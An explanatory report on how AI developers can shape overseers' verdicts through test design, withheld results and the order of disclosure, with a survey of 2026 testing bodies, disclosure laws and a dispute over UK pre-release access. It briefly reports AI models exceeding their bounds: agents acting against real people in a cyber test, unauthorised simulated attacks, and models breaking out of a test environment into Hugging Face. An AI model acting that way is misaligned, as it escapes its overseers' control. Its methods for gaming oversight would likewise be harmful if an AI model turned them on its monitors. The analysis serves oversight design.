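# Selective disclosure and sequencing by AI developers facing several overseers

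## How choosing the evidence and the order can change a verdict

An AI developer that wants to release an advanced model often has to satisfy several overseers, which are outside bodies whose verdicts on the model affect its release or use. A government institute may test the model for dangerous capabilities, a regulator may have the power to block it, and an independent evaluator may publish an opinion that customers rely on. Selective disclosure means showing an overseer only some of the existing results, or showing different overseers different results. Sequencing means choosing the order in which overseers receive evidence or give verdicts. A developer can do either without making a false statement, and either can turn a refusal into a clearance.

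Suppose one developer takes one model to the institute, the regulator and the evaluator. The developer owns the model, ran most of the tests and arranges the meetings, so it decides what each overseer sees and when. Company policies can leave both decisions open. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of developers' published safety policies, quotes one company that will "aim to share relevant information with appropriate government authorities" if a model reaches a critical capability level and poses an unmitigated risk to the public. The promise sets no deadline, and the reviewers point out that the company would still decide what the government receives.

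### Prior, posterior and threshold

An overseer starts with a prior, its estimate of how likely the model is to be safe enough. After seeing evidence, it revises this estimate to a posterior. Say the institute's prior is 0.5, and it runs a test that gives the right answer 70% of the time, whether the model is safe or not. Out of 100 such models, 50 are safe, and 35 of those pass. The other 50 are unsafe, and 15 of those pass. So 35 of the 50 passing models are safe, and a pass raises the institute's estimate to 0.7. A fail lowers it to 0.3.

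Longer chains of evidence are quicker to work out in odds. Each favourable finding of this quality multiplies the odds that the model is safe by 7/3, and each unfavourable one divides them by 7/3, so one of each cancels out. Two independent favourable findings raise even odds to 49 to 9, a posterior probability of about 0.84.

Whether 0.7 is high enough depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. *Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2021) assigns a loss of q to wrongly saying yes and 1 − q to wrongly saying no. If the posterior probability that the model is safe is μ, clearing it has an expected loss of q(1 − μ) and refusing it has an expected loss of (1 − q)μ. Clearing has the lower expected loss once μ exceeds q, so q is the approval threshold. A body that considers releasing an unsafe model four times as harmful as blocking a safe one has a threshold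 of 0.8, so it refuses at 0.7 and clears at 0.84. A body that considers the two mistakes equally bad has a threshold of 0.5 and would clear the model after the first favourable finding, so the two bodies can honestly reach different verdicts on the same file.

### A truthful test that clears unsafe models

A developer that knows the threshold can design its tests to reach it. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows how, using the example of a prosecutor who wants a conviction and a judge who wants the right answer. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, including whom to subpoena and which forensic tests to order, but must by law report the results, whatever they are. Bayesian persuasion means influencing someone by choosing in advance which test to run and report, without ever lying about the result.

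A developer can be in the same position as the prosecutor. Suppose the overseer believes there is a 0.3 probability that a model is safe and approves it only if that probability reaches 0.5. Without further evidence, it refuses. The developer picks a test that every safe model passes and that an unsafe model passes with probability 3/7. It could do this by limiting the hours of adversarial testing, or by leaving out the prompts that most often draw out dangerous behaviour. It tells the overseer exactly how the test works and reports the result whether the model passes or fails.

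Out of 100 models, the test passes all 30 safe ones and 3/7 of the 70 unsafe ones, which is another 30. Half of the 60 passing models are safe, so the overseer's posterior probability of safety after a pass is 0.5, just enough for a clearance. The 40 that fail are all unsafe. The overseer therefore clears 60% of the models, even though it knows that 70% are unsafe and that the developer designed the test to win as many clearances as possible.

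Here is how that compares with other tests the developer could have run, again per 100 models of which 30 are safe:

| Test | Safe models passing | Unsafe models passing | Clearances | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0 | 30 |
| Perfectly accurate | 30 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| Right 70% of the time | 21 | 21 | 42 | 30 |
| The developer's design | 30 | 30 | 60 | 30 |

The last column is the one that should worry an overseer. With no test, the overseer refuses every model and so wrongly blocks 30 safe ones, whereas with the developer's test it wrongly clears 30 unsafe ones. The test is worth nothing to an overseer that minds both mistakes equally, but it gets the developer twice as many clearances as a perfect test would.

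No test design can get more than 60 of the 100 models cleared. A posterior of 0.5 after a pass requires at least half of the passing models to be safe, and only 30 are safe. The maximum share cleared is the prior divided by the threshold, so an overseer with a threshold of 0.8 would clear at most 37.5%. Kamenica and Gentzkow state the constraint as a rule that the posteriors must average out to the prior (here 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3). Bayes's rule puts no other limit on the designer. They also prove that no other form of communication works better for the persuader than the best-designed test when the audience reasons correctly. If the prior already exceeds the threshold, the developer's best plan is to supply no evidence, since it already has clearance and a new test could only lose it.

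All of this assumes an overseer that calculates perfectly. Fréchette and colleagues tested a close copy of the prosecutor's problem as part of a larger laboratory experiment with 384 New York University undergraduates. A ball was drawn from an urn containing one red ball and two blue ones. The receiver earned $2 for guessing its colour correctly, and the sender earned $2 whenever the receiver guessed red. Many receivers did not update their beliefs as Bayes's rule requires, although they did respond to better information in the right direction. So the 60% is a benchmark, and a real agency could do better or worse.

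### Information cascades

When several overseers judge in turn, each verdict is also evidence for the next overseer. *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) illustrates the consequence with two restaurants, A and B. Everyone starts out thinking A has a 51% chance of being the better one. Of 100 diners, 99 have private tips in favour of B, but the one whose tip favours A chooses first and picks A. The second diner's tip and the first diner's choice cancel out, so she falls back on the 51% and also picks A. Her choice gives the third diner no information, so he is in the same position she was, as is everyone after him, and all 100 choose A.

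Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) named this phenomenon an information cascade in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*. In a cascade, people make the same decision one after another because the later ones do best to follow the earlier ones and ignore their own information. One of their examples, a journal referee who learns that two other journals have already rejected the manuscript, resembles the case of overseers.

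In a simple case, the institute, the regulator and the evaluator each start with an even prior and a threshold of 0.5. Each runs its own test, which is right 70% of the time, and sees the earlier verdicts but not the findings behind them. The institute gets a favourable finding, which raises its probability that the system is safe to 0.7, so it clears the system. The regulator would also clear it after a favourable finding. An unfavourable finding would leave the regulator at exactly 0.5. If it settles ties by following its own finding, as Banerjee assumes people do, it would then refuse. The regulator clears the system, so the evaluator can infer that both findings were favourable.

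The evaluator's own finding is unfavourable. A safe model produces two favourable results and one unfavourable with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.147, and an unsafe model does so with probability 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.063. The posterior probability that the model is safe is therefore 0.147 / (0.147 + 0.063) = 0.7. Given the information it has, the evaluator is right to clear the model, even though the model failed the evaluator's test.

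The evaluator would have cleared the model whatever it found, so its verdict gives later readers no information. A minister who assumes that three clearances mean three favourable findings would put the probability that the model is safe at 0.93, but the verdicts reveal only two such findings, which justify 0.84.

The tie-breaking rule makes some difference. In Bikhchandani and colleagues' model, a tied judge tosses a coin, which makes the regulator's clearance weaker evidence and leaves the evaluator at about 0.57, still above the threshold. Under this rule, a formula in *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) gives a long queue about a 75% chance of settling on the correct verdict, only five percentage points more than the 70% for a single overseer working alone.

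If the later overseers had seen the earlier findings as well as the verdicts, their accuracy would have kept rising towards certainty. Confidentiality makes this kind of sharing harder. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) considers, as one option, having evaluators publish that a review took place, with its purpose and dates, but none of its findings. The paper says this may make developers more willing to let evaluators in, but would tell outsiders nothing about what the evaluators found. A later overseer that sees the model go on sale after such a review may well infer a favourable finding, but would be unable to judge how strong it was.

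The example also assumes that the two earlier findings are independent. If the institute and the regulator both used the same results from the developer, their two clearances count as only one favourable finding. The evaluator's estimate should then be 0.5, and it would refuse if it breaks ties by following its own finding. An evaluator that does not know the results were shared will count the same evidence twice.

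Cascades are easier to stop than their length suggests. An evaluator with a threshold of 0.8 would refuse at 0.7, so its own finding still decides its verdict. Bikhchandani and colleagues also show that one piece of public evidence can break a long cascade, even if that evidence is slightly weaker than a single judge's private finding. This is because the cascade still rests on the information of the first few people, however many have joined since.

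People in experiments also follow others less readily than the theory predicts. Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, pooled 13 experiments and found that the average player overruled a private signal only when the odds against it were worse than 2 to 1, a probability of about 0.67. Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), in a comment on that paper, *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, corrected how it estimated payoffs and used a slightly different set of 30,683 decisions. They found that players followed others in 60% of the cases where that was the better choice, compared with Weizsäcker's 44%, and that the typical player switched once the chance that following was right reached about 0.61. At 0.7, the evaluator is slightly above both thresholds. Players in a laboratory game have no statutory duty or professional reputation at stake, so these figures are at best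 a rough guide to how agencies behave, but they make it plausible that a developer could deliberately start a cascade by choosing who goes first.

### Designing, hiding and timing

A developer might design a test, hide a result, or time a disclosure to change an overseer's verdict. These tactics work differently, and an overseer that guards against one can remain exposed to the others.

The developer designs the test before there is any result. In the prosecutor's problem, the overseer knows how the test works and learns every outcome, so its beliefs are accurate. Half of the models it clears at a 0.5 probability of safety really are safe. The overseer can complain that the test was weak, but it has no grounds to call the developer dishonest.

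A developer can leave an overseer with a false belief by hiding results it already has. Suppose the developer runs the 70% test five times, independently, and shows the overseer only one pass. An unsafe model passes at least once in five runs with probability 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 0.83. An overseer that starts with an even prior and thinks it has seen the only run raises its probability that the model is safe to 0.7. If it knew how the developer had picked that run, it would raise that probability only to about 0.55.

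There is already a documented case of such selection in AI, though it involved a public ranking and not an overseer. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that Chatbot Arena, a widely used chatbot leaderboard, let a handful of companies test several variants in private and retract scores they did not like. Meta tested 27 private variants before releasing Llama 4. Picking the best score among different variants inflates it in the same way as picking the best of repeat runs of one test.

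In theory, hiding a result should often fail. If the overseer knows that a result exists, silence counts against the developer. The developer with the best result shows it, which makes silence look worse, so the one with the next-best result shows it too, and so on until only the one with the worst stays silent. Laboratory evidence partly supports this. In one version of their experiment, Fréchette and colleagues let senders stay silent but not lie. Senders chose a reporting rule in advance and could change it after seeing the ball. The correlation between the truth and a perfectly rational receiver's guess was 0.83 under the original rules and 0.99 under the revised ones. But earlier experiments that the paper reviews found that receivers were too trusting when a sender said nothing. The receiver in these games also always knows that the sender has seen the ball, whereas an overseer that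 has never heard of a test has no reason to suspect that a developer is withholding its result.

A missing result does not prove a guilty motive, because outsiders can't easily tell why it was withheld. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) notes that developers may hold back stress-test results because they point to weak safeguards, and also that publishing details of monitoring or security could help attackers.

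A developer can change a verdict by delaying a result, without altering the test or the result. For example, suppose a bad result arrives on 10 March, two days before the regulator decides, and the developer sends it to all three overseers on 1 April. Every overseer then has the result, but the regulator has already cleared the model without it. Delay can also change how people interpret the evidence. *Not Only What but Also When* (Guttman, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2014) models a manager who may learn several facts over time and voluntarily discloses them to investors. Investors in the model interpret later disclosures more favourably, even though the time at which the manager learns a fact is unrelated to the firm's value.

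Khantadze, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2024), in *Persuasion with Multiple Actions*, study order directly, using the example of a multinational company under investigation in several countries. A sender that can approach decision-makers one after another never does worse than one that must address them all at once, because it can always choose to stay quiet in a given round. The result assumes that decisions are final, even if new information comes to light. That assumption holds for the regulator that cleared the model on 12 March only if it has no power to reopen the case in April.

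## Recording which bodies see a frontier model, what they see and when

An overseer can correct for selective disclosure and sequencing only if it knows who else has seen the model, which version they saw and when. Developers and overseers publish only some of this information for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day. As of December 2026, the main government testers in Britain and the United States see an unreleased model only if its developer agrees. A European Union office can demand evidence, but no law requires a developer to show every overseer the same thing.

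### Testers that depend on consent

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the British government's science and technology department and dates from November 2023. Leading companies have let it test their models before release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026) that it has no legal power to make them do so and would need legislation to get it. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), AISI says it aims to contribute to industry-wide standards without seeking to mandate requirements.

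Its American counterpart is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), within the Department of Commerce's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It appears in older records as the US AI Safety Institute, its name until June 2025, and then as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In late October, FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) described the center as "recently renamed."

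The center also works through voluntary agreements with developers. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists these agreements in the center's remit, along with unclassified tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks. The center must also guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. Overseers abroad that rely on its assessments should know that it has both roles.

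Those agreements give the center access that ordinary customers don't have. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reported that the center, then still named CAISI, had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on models that were still unreleased. Developers frequently provide versions with reduced safeguards, or none, so that testers can measure the model's capabilities. The May announcement added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI as partners. The agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI date from 2024 and continue in renegotiated form, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

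Test results can be shared within the US government. Evaluators from other agencies may join the tests, and a group of experts from several agencies gives regular feedback. Much less is shared outside the government. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, reported in November 2026 that the center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials also told the Associated Press that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

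"Stopped" may be slightly too strong, since the center's news page has an item on GLM-5.3, a Chinese model released in mid-August. But all the model assessments NIST lists there for 2026 cover Chinese systems, so a British tester can read the center's opinion of DeepSeek's latest model but not its opinion of the companies that signed the agreements.

A second American route involves the National Security Agency (NSA). In June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which told officials to design a voluntary framework for early access. Under the framework, a developer can give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The NSA's director decides which models are covered, using a classified measure of cyber capability.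 The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or pre-clearance.

This makes it hard for outsiders to record whether the NSA has seen a model. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the arrangement because the same official sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside check. It also notes that the order gives no criteria for choosing trusted partners. Officials finalised the framework in August, but the White House had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. A foreign overseer may therefore not know that the NSA has examined a model, let alone what it was looking for.

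METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models and has reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports, has no legal powers. It sees what a developer agrees to show it, on terms that the two negotiate. Those terms can also limit what other overseers learn. When METR published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025, it disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had required the right to review and approve the text. Developers' safety policies include some commitments to outside review, but developers can rewrite those policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies that have published one.

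Other private evaluators work under contract to developers, governments or both, so two findings can look more independent than they are. Scale AI, which builds tests, worked with CAISSI on DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions, and ran about 30 frontier models on it. Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that the government must analyse the results and make the policy decisions itself. If CAISSI and Scale each reported that a model did well on DualChem, a third overseer should count the two reports as one finding, because both would have used the same questions.

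### What testers learn from each other

The British and American bodies have shared more than any other pair. They agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly and share access to them, and that year they published joint pre-release evaluations of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

UK AISI and CAISI worked together again in July 2026 on Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out a week after the model's release and a few days before Moonshot planned to publish its weights, the files that let anyone run it. The testers found that Kimi K3 was well behind the best American models at hacking. On average it reached step 17 of a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the leaders, although it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

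Joint work of this kind removes the cause of an information cascade, which is that each overseer sees the earlier verdicts but not the findings behind them. It also leaves later readers with less independent evidence than they might assume from seeing two signatures. The overall cyber score for Kimi K3 came from a single benchmark with 41 tasks, because the way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests the two bodies could run. A regulator elsewhere should record the Kimi K3 assessment as one finding that two bodies endorse.

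This kind of sharing depends on the two governments' willingness to cooperate. When a developer signs separate agreements with each body, nothing guarantees that both will see the same material. Microsoft signed such agreements in May 2026, as it described in *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*.

A wider network has members in Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the EU, the UK and the US. Its main product so far is a guide to good practice, completed in July 2026, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). A common method would make verdicts easier to compare, but an overseer in Tokyo would still need another way to find out what a developer had shown the overseer in London.

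### What the law makes developers report

The EU AI Office, which supervises general-purpose AI for the European Commission, has much stronger powers. Under the AI Act, the Commission can require a developer to hand over documents and, if those are not enough, demand access to the model to evaluate it itself. It can also restrict the model's availability on the European market or withdraw it, and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026.

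Developers can show that they comply with the Act by signing the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused when the code came out in 2025. The table compares the code's reporting duties with those in California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and New York's RAISE Act.

| Rule | What the developer must report | Who receives it | Deadline |
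|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | Its assessment of the model's most serious risks, with test results | EU AI Office | By release, or up to 15 working days later with an interim report |
| SB 53 | A summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results | The public | By release |
| SB 53 | A summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from using its models internally | California's Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets |
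| SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Safety incidents | New York State | 72 hours |

The EU code comes closest to making one overseer's findings available to another. In its report to the AI Office, a developer must include any available reports from the independent evaluators it used, or explain why it used none. It must also include random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from the tests, which makes it harder to show only flattering examples. But existing confidentiality obligations override the duty to pass on evaluators' reports, so the AI Office could never see an unfavourable conclusion from an evaluator that signed a strict agreement with the developer. The exception for late reports also allows a model to be on sale for three weeks before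 the office has the full report.

SB 53 requires less. The developer must say how far it involved outside evaluators, but it does not have to publish their reports or list every body that saw the model. It writes the summary itself, though the law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It may remove trade secrets and security details if it explains the removals as far as those concerns allow and keeps the full text for five years. The full text could help an investigator later compare what the company knew with what it published. The law gives the state no power to test a model or block its release. How much the law reveals will depend partly on how officials apply it. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, that California's choices will affect AI governance well beyond the state.

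New York's law will add another recipient for incident reports, with a shorter deadline. Overseers learn from such reports that something has gone wrong, but not which tests the developer ran before release or who saw the results.

Congress had not passed a law on frontier AI testing by early December 2026. One pending bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers of the most advanced systems to join a Department of Energy testing programme and hand over material on request, including code and model weights. Developers that did not comply could not deploy their systems, so the United States would have a testing body that does not depend on their consent.

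California may pass incident reports on to the federal government but does not have to. None of the rules in the table creates disclosure parity, which is a duty to give every overseer the same evidence at the same time, including any earlier refusals. A developer could comply with every rule while giving the AI Office a full report, Californians a summary and METR something else under a confidentiality agreement. It would not have to tell any of them that another body had objected.

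### The dispute over who tests first

At the start of September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, a model for cybersecurity and life sciences, without first giving it to the UK AI Security Institute. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that this was the first time the company had bypassed the institute. Anthropic's announcement said the model was "only available to a set of US organisations" and that the company was working with the US government to extend access to partners at home and abroad. The Cabinet Office replied that the institute "continues to collaborate closely" with industry partners, including Anthropic.

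Anthropic distributes Mythos 5.1 through two verification programmes, one for defensive security professionals and one for life scientists. Jones calls the recipients "vetting organisations", but they look more like customers that Anthropic had vetted than evaluators of the model. An overseer should not take their access to mean that they had cleared it.

In August, the UK institute reported that AI agents had taken sustained action against real people during one of its cyber tests, and it paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. It could resume most of its testing only around the end of September, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Such a pause would be an innocent reason for a missing test, but it seems unlikely to be the whole explanation here, because the institute did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in the week of its release,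 and neither Anthropic nor the two governments publicly cited the pause.

On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from the UK AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

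A senior US official told Politico that the policy was meant to make sure American systems were secure before the models went to partners. The official also said that the developers were "American companies" and that the government had followed it "with every new frontier model".

The security reason is plausible. A model that is good at finding software flaws could help an attacker who got hold of it, so a government might want to fix its own systems before anyone else has the model. Executive Order 14409 pairs early access with a programme to find and patch vulnerabilities. But this reason applies mainly to models with strong cyber capabilities, whereas the policy the official described covers every new frontier model. Nobody outside the government can easily check whether that had been the policy all along, because the testing framework was still unpublished two weeks earlier.

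The companies gave no reasons. Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg. Politico reported that Anthropic appeared to have agreed to the request so far. Henry de Zoete, the UK institute's director, acknowledged that the institute did not have access to Anthropic's model.

The request was not legally binding, but the companies had reason to take it seriously. Over the summer, the Trump administration had banned exports of the previous generation of Anthropic's model after the Commerce Department raised concerns that users could get around its safeguards. The administration later restored access. A developer that has lost its foreign customers once may not feel free to refuse a request about foreign testers, even under a formally voluntary framework.

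On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the administration was again letting developers give the UK institute early access. The administration did not publicly explain the reversal. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters, whose story The Straits Times published as *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that the institute regained access after 17 days, which is the time between the two newspaper reports. The White House must have made its request before Politico heard of it, and Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 about three weeks before that. Relying on the press dates would therefore date the institute's loss of access too late.

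In this dispute, a government set the order, with one overseer asking to go before another, whereas theoretical models of sequencing involve a company that arranges the order to win approvals. The later overseer can face much the same problem in either case. If the UK institute had received a model after an American review, it would have known that the United States had let the model go ahead but, because CAISI publishes so little, it might not have known what the review found.

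No documented case shows an AI developer choosing the order in which overseers saw a model to influence a later verdict. Mythos 5.1 is the closest candidate, because Anthropic released it before the White House request became public. It is unclear whether the company or the government first proposed the restriction to American organisations, and nothing suggests that either wanted to sway the British testers. This lack of cases is only weak evidence that developers never do this, since the emails and meeting records that would reveal it are private.

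### The disclosure log

An overseer can keep the record as a log with six columns and add a row whenever a body receives a different version of the model or new evidence. The log is useful only if its entries are precise.

- **Body.** List every organisation that examined the model in order to judge it, including any that declined or never received access. Leave out customers.
- **Model version.** The product name is not enough. CAISSI often tests models without safeguards, while another evaluator may get the version that the public will use. The first learns what the model can do, and the second learns what an ordinary user can get it to do. Both could be right while reaching opposite verdicts.
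- **Evidence.** Separate tests that the body ran itself from results that the developer supplied, and name any shared benchmark. Say how many times the developer ran each test, since it may have reported only the best run.
- **Date.** Record when the evidence arrived as well as when the body gave its verdict. Otherwise, the log will not show that a regulator decided before a result reached it.
- **Verdict.** Write "none" if the body gave no verdict and "unknown" if it may have given one in private. Add later findings as new rows. On 28 September, for example, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. The model had by then been on the market for more than three weeks.
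- **What it knew of others.** Say whether the body had seen other overseers' findings, only their verdicts, or only the fact that a review had taken place. An overseer needs this column to work out how many independent findings lie behind a row of clearances.

The log below covers the release of Mythos 5.1 as fully as public facts allow. "Unknown" means that press reports and official documents do not settle the point.

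| Body | Model version | Evidence | Date | Verdict | What it knew of others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | None before release | None for 5.1, but it had tested the earlier Mythos 5 | No access by 25 September | None before release | Unknown |
| CAISSI | Unknown | Unknown, but it has a testing agreement with Anthropic | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| NSA | Unknown | Unknown, but the voluntary framework allows early access | Up to 30 days before other trusted partners, if at all | Unknown | Unknown |
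| EU AI Office | Unknown | Probably no report due, as the release was limited to US organisations | – | Unknown | Unknown |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | Not tested | Periodic summaries of risks from internal use, contents unknown | Every three months, or on Anthropic's own schedule | None, as it has no power to clear or block a model | Unknown |
| METR | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

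## Calculating what a developer gains from the order

An overseer that has filled in a disclosure log can use a method from Khantadze and colleagues (*Journal of Political Economy*, 2025) to estimate how much the developer stood to gain from the recorded order. Their model has one sender and any number of receivers. Each receiver has its own yes-or-no question and acts according to how likely it thinks the answer is yes. The questions can be related, so that evidence about one also shifts beliefs about another. The sender's total benefit is the sum of what it gets from each receiver's action. For a developer, that total could simply be the number of clearances.

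The sender can release all its evidence in one result, after which all the receivers decide at the same time. Or it can release the evidence in stages, publishing a new result before each receiver decides in turn. Later receivers see everything published so far, and nobody can take back a decision.

### Two overseers judging one model

One of the paper's examples can be applied to two overseers judging the same model. Both have a prior of 0.5 that the model is safe. The lenient overseer clears the model if that probability reaches 0.6, and the strict one if it reaches 0.8. If we picture 24 such models, 12 of them safe, we can work in whole numbers.

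Suppose first that the developer must show both bodies the same evidence at the same time. Its best test passes all 12 safe models and 3 of the unsafe ones. Of the 15 that pass, 12 are safe, so the posterior is 0.8 and both bodies clear all 15, for a total of 30 clearances, or 1.25 per model. An easier test could pass 20 models, but the strict body would clear none of them, so the developer would get only 20 clearances.

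Now suppose the developer goes to the lenient body first. It publishes the easier test, which the 12 safe models and 8 unsafe ones pass. The posterior probability that a passing model is safe is 12/20, or 0.6, and the lenient body clears all 20. The developer then puts those 20 through a harder test, which the 12 safe models and 3 of the 8 unsafe ones pass. The strict body clears these 15. The total is 35 clearances, or about 1.458 per model.

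| Procedure, per 24 models | Lenient body clears | of which unsafe | Strict body clears | of which unsafe | Clearances per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A perfect test, shown to both | 12 | 0 | 12 | 0 | 1 |
| One designed test, shown to both | 15 | 3 | 15 | 3 | 1.25 |
| Strict body first | 15 | 3 | 15 | 3 | 1.25 |
| Lenient body first | 20 | 8 | 15 | 3 | 1.458 |

The developer gains nothing by going to the strict body first. The paper's formula for a fixed order gives 1.25 in that case, the same as telling both at once. Evidence good enough for the strict body is more than the lenient one needs, and the models that fail the test are all unsafe, so the developer cannot persuade either body to approve any more models.

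The developer's gain leaves the lenient body worse off, because the chance that a model is unsafe and the lenient body clears it rises from 1/8 to 1/3. In 5/24 of cases, the lenient body clears a model that the strict body later refuses, and all of those models are unsafe. The strict body wrongly clears 1/8 of models either way. It sees both results and ignores the earlier verdict, so the developer's gain doesn't depend on an information cascade.

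When the lenient body goes first, it does no better than it would with no evidence. At its threshold of 0.6, each wrong clearance is a loss of 0.6 and each wrong refusal a loss of 0.4. Refusing all 24 models unseen would wrongly block 12 safe ones, a loss of 4.8. Going first, it wrongly clears 8 unsafe ones, which is also a loss of 4.8. When both bodies see the same test, its loss is only 1.8, because the developer has to meet the strict body's standard and the lenient body benefits too.

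An overseer can put its own estimates into the same calculation. Let p be the prior and a and b the two thresholds, with p < a < b ≤ 2a. Telling both bodies at once earns the developer 2p/b clearances, and going to the lenient one first earns p/a + p/b. The gain is therefore p(1/a − 1/b), which is 5/24 here. A developer gains most from the order when its overseers have very different standards. The gain is zero if the thresholds are equal, about 0.06 if they are 0.6 and 0.65, and about 0.38 if they are 0.55 and 0.95.

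If the prior is already above the lenient threshold, the developer does best to ask for the lenient body's verdict before publishing anything, then design a test for the strict body alone. With a prior of 0.7, for example, it averages 1.875 clearances per model instead of 1.75.

### Whether verdicts are final

The developer's gain in the example is entirely the five clearances that the lenient body would regret after seeing the second test. If that body could and did withdraw them, the developer would be back to 30. The assumption that verdicts are final therefore matters more than any other in the model.

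This holds only partly for AI. The European Commission can withdraw a model that is already on sale, but its spokesman Thomas Regnier said on 11 September that it could do so "in extreme cases and where necessary" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Commission may well leave a clearance in place when later evidence is merely disappointing.

An overseer also can't act on new evidence until it learns of it. In July, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face from outside their test environment. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post.

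The UK institute, CAISI and METR can publish a new opinion at any time, but they issue no licence that they could revoke. If anyone can download an AI model's weights, even a regulator that reverses its decision can't recall the copies already made. The formal model's assumption is close to the truth in such cases.

### Why working in stages pays

Khantadze and colleagues compare every procedure with an upper limit they call the first-best payoff. This is the sum of the most the sender could get from each receiver if that receiver were the only one. In the example, the developer could win at most 20 clearances from the lenient body and 15 from the strict one, so the limit is 35. A developer could reach it by speaking to each body privately, because evidence meant for one would never reach the other.

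Their first theorem is that the best sequence beats telling everyone at once if, and only if, telling everyone at once falls short of this limit. The proof starts from the best single announcement. If that falls short, at least one receiver is getting the wrong amount of information from the sender's point of view. There are two ways to fix this:

- If the receiver is getting too much, the sender moves it to the front and shows it a vaguer version of the result. It then publishes the full result for the others.
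- If the receiver is getting too little, the sender moves it to the back and adds a further result after the others have decided.

Either way, the other receivers see the same information as before, so the sender loses nothing with them. In the example, the lenient body was getting too much information, and the developer gained by moving it to the front.

The order stops mattering when the overseers' questions are unrelated. For example, one body might be judging the model's cyber capabilities and the other its handling of personal data, where the answer to one question is no evidence about the other. With the same prior and thresholds, the developer can then publish both tests at once and still get 1.458, since the result meant for one body doesn't affect the other body's decision.

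A developer can also gain from the order when overseers want opposite things. A health agency might want a model that answers detailed questions about pathogens, while a security agency wants one that refuses them. If each has a threshold of 0.8 and a prior of 0.5, and exactly one of them can be right to approve, a single announcement wins at most one approval. The developer gets 1.156 approvals on average by working in stages, because it sometimes wins over the first agency with weak evidence and then the second with stronger evidence pointing the other way.

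The paper gives a real example of this from American courts. A prosecutor told one court that Mr Stumpf had played the main part in a murder. Several months later, the same prosecutor presented evidence to the same judge that another man, Mr Wesley, had fired the shots.

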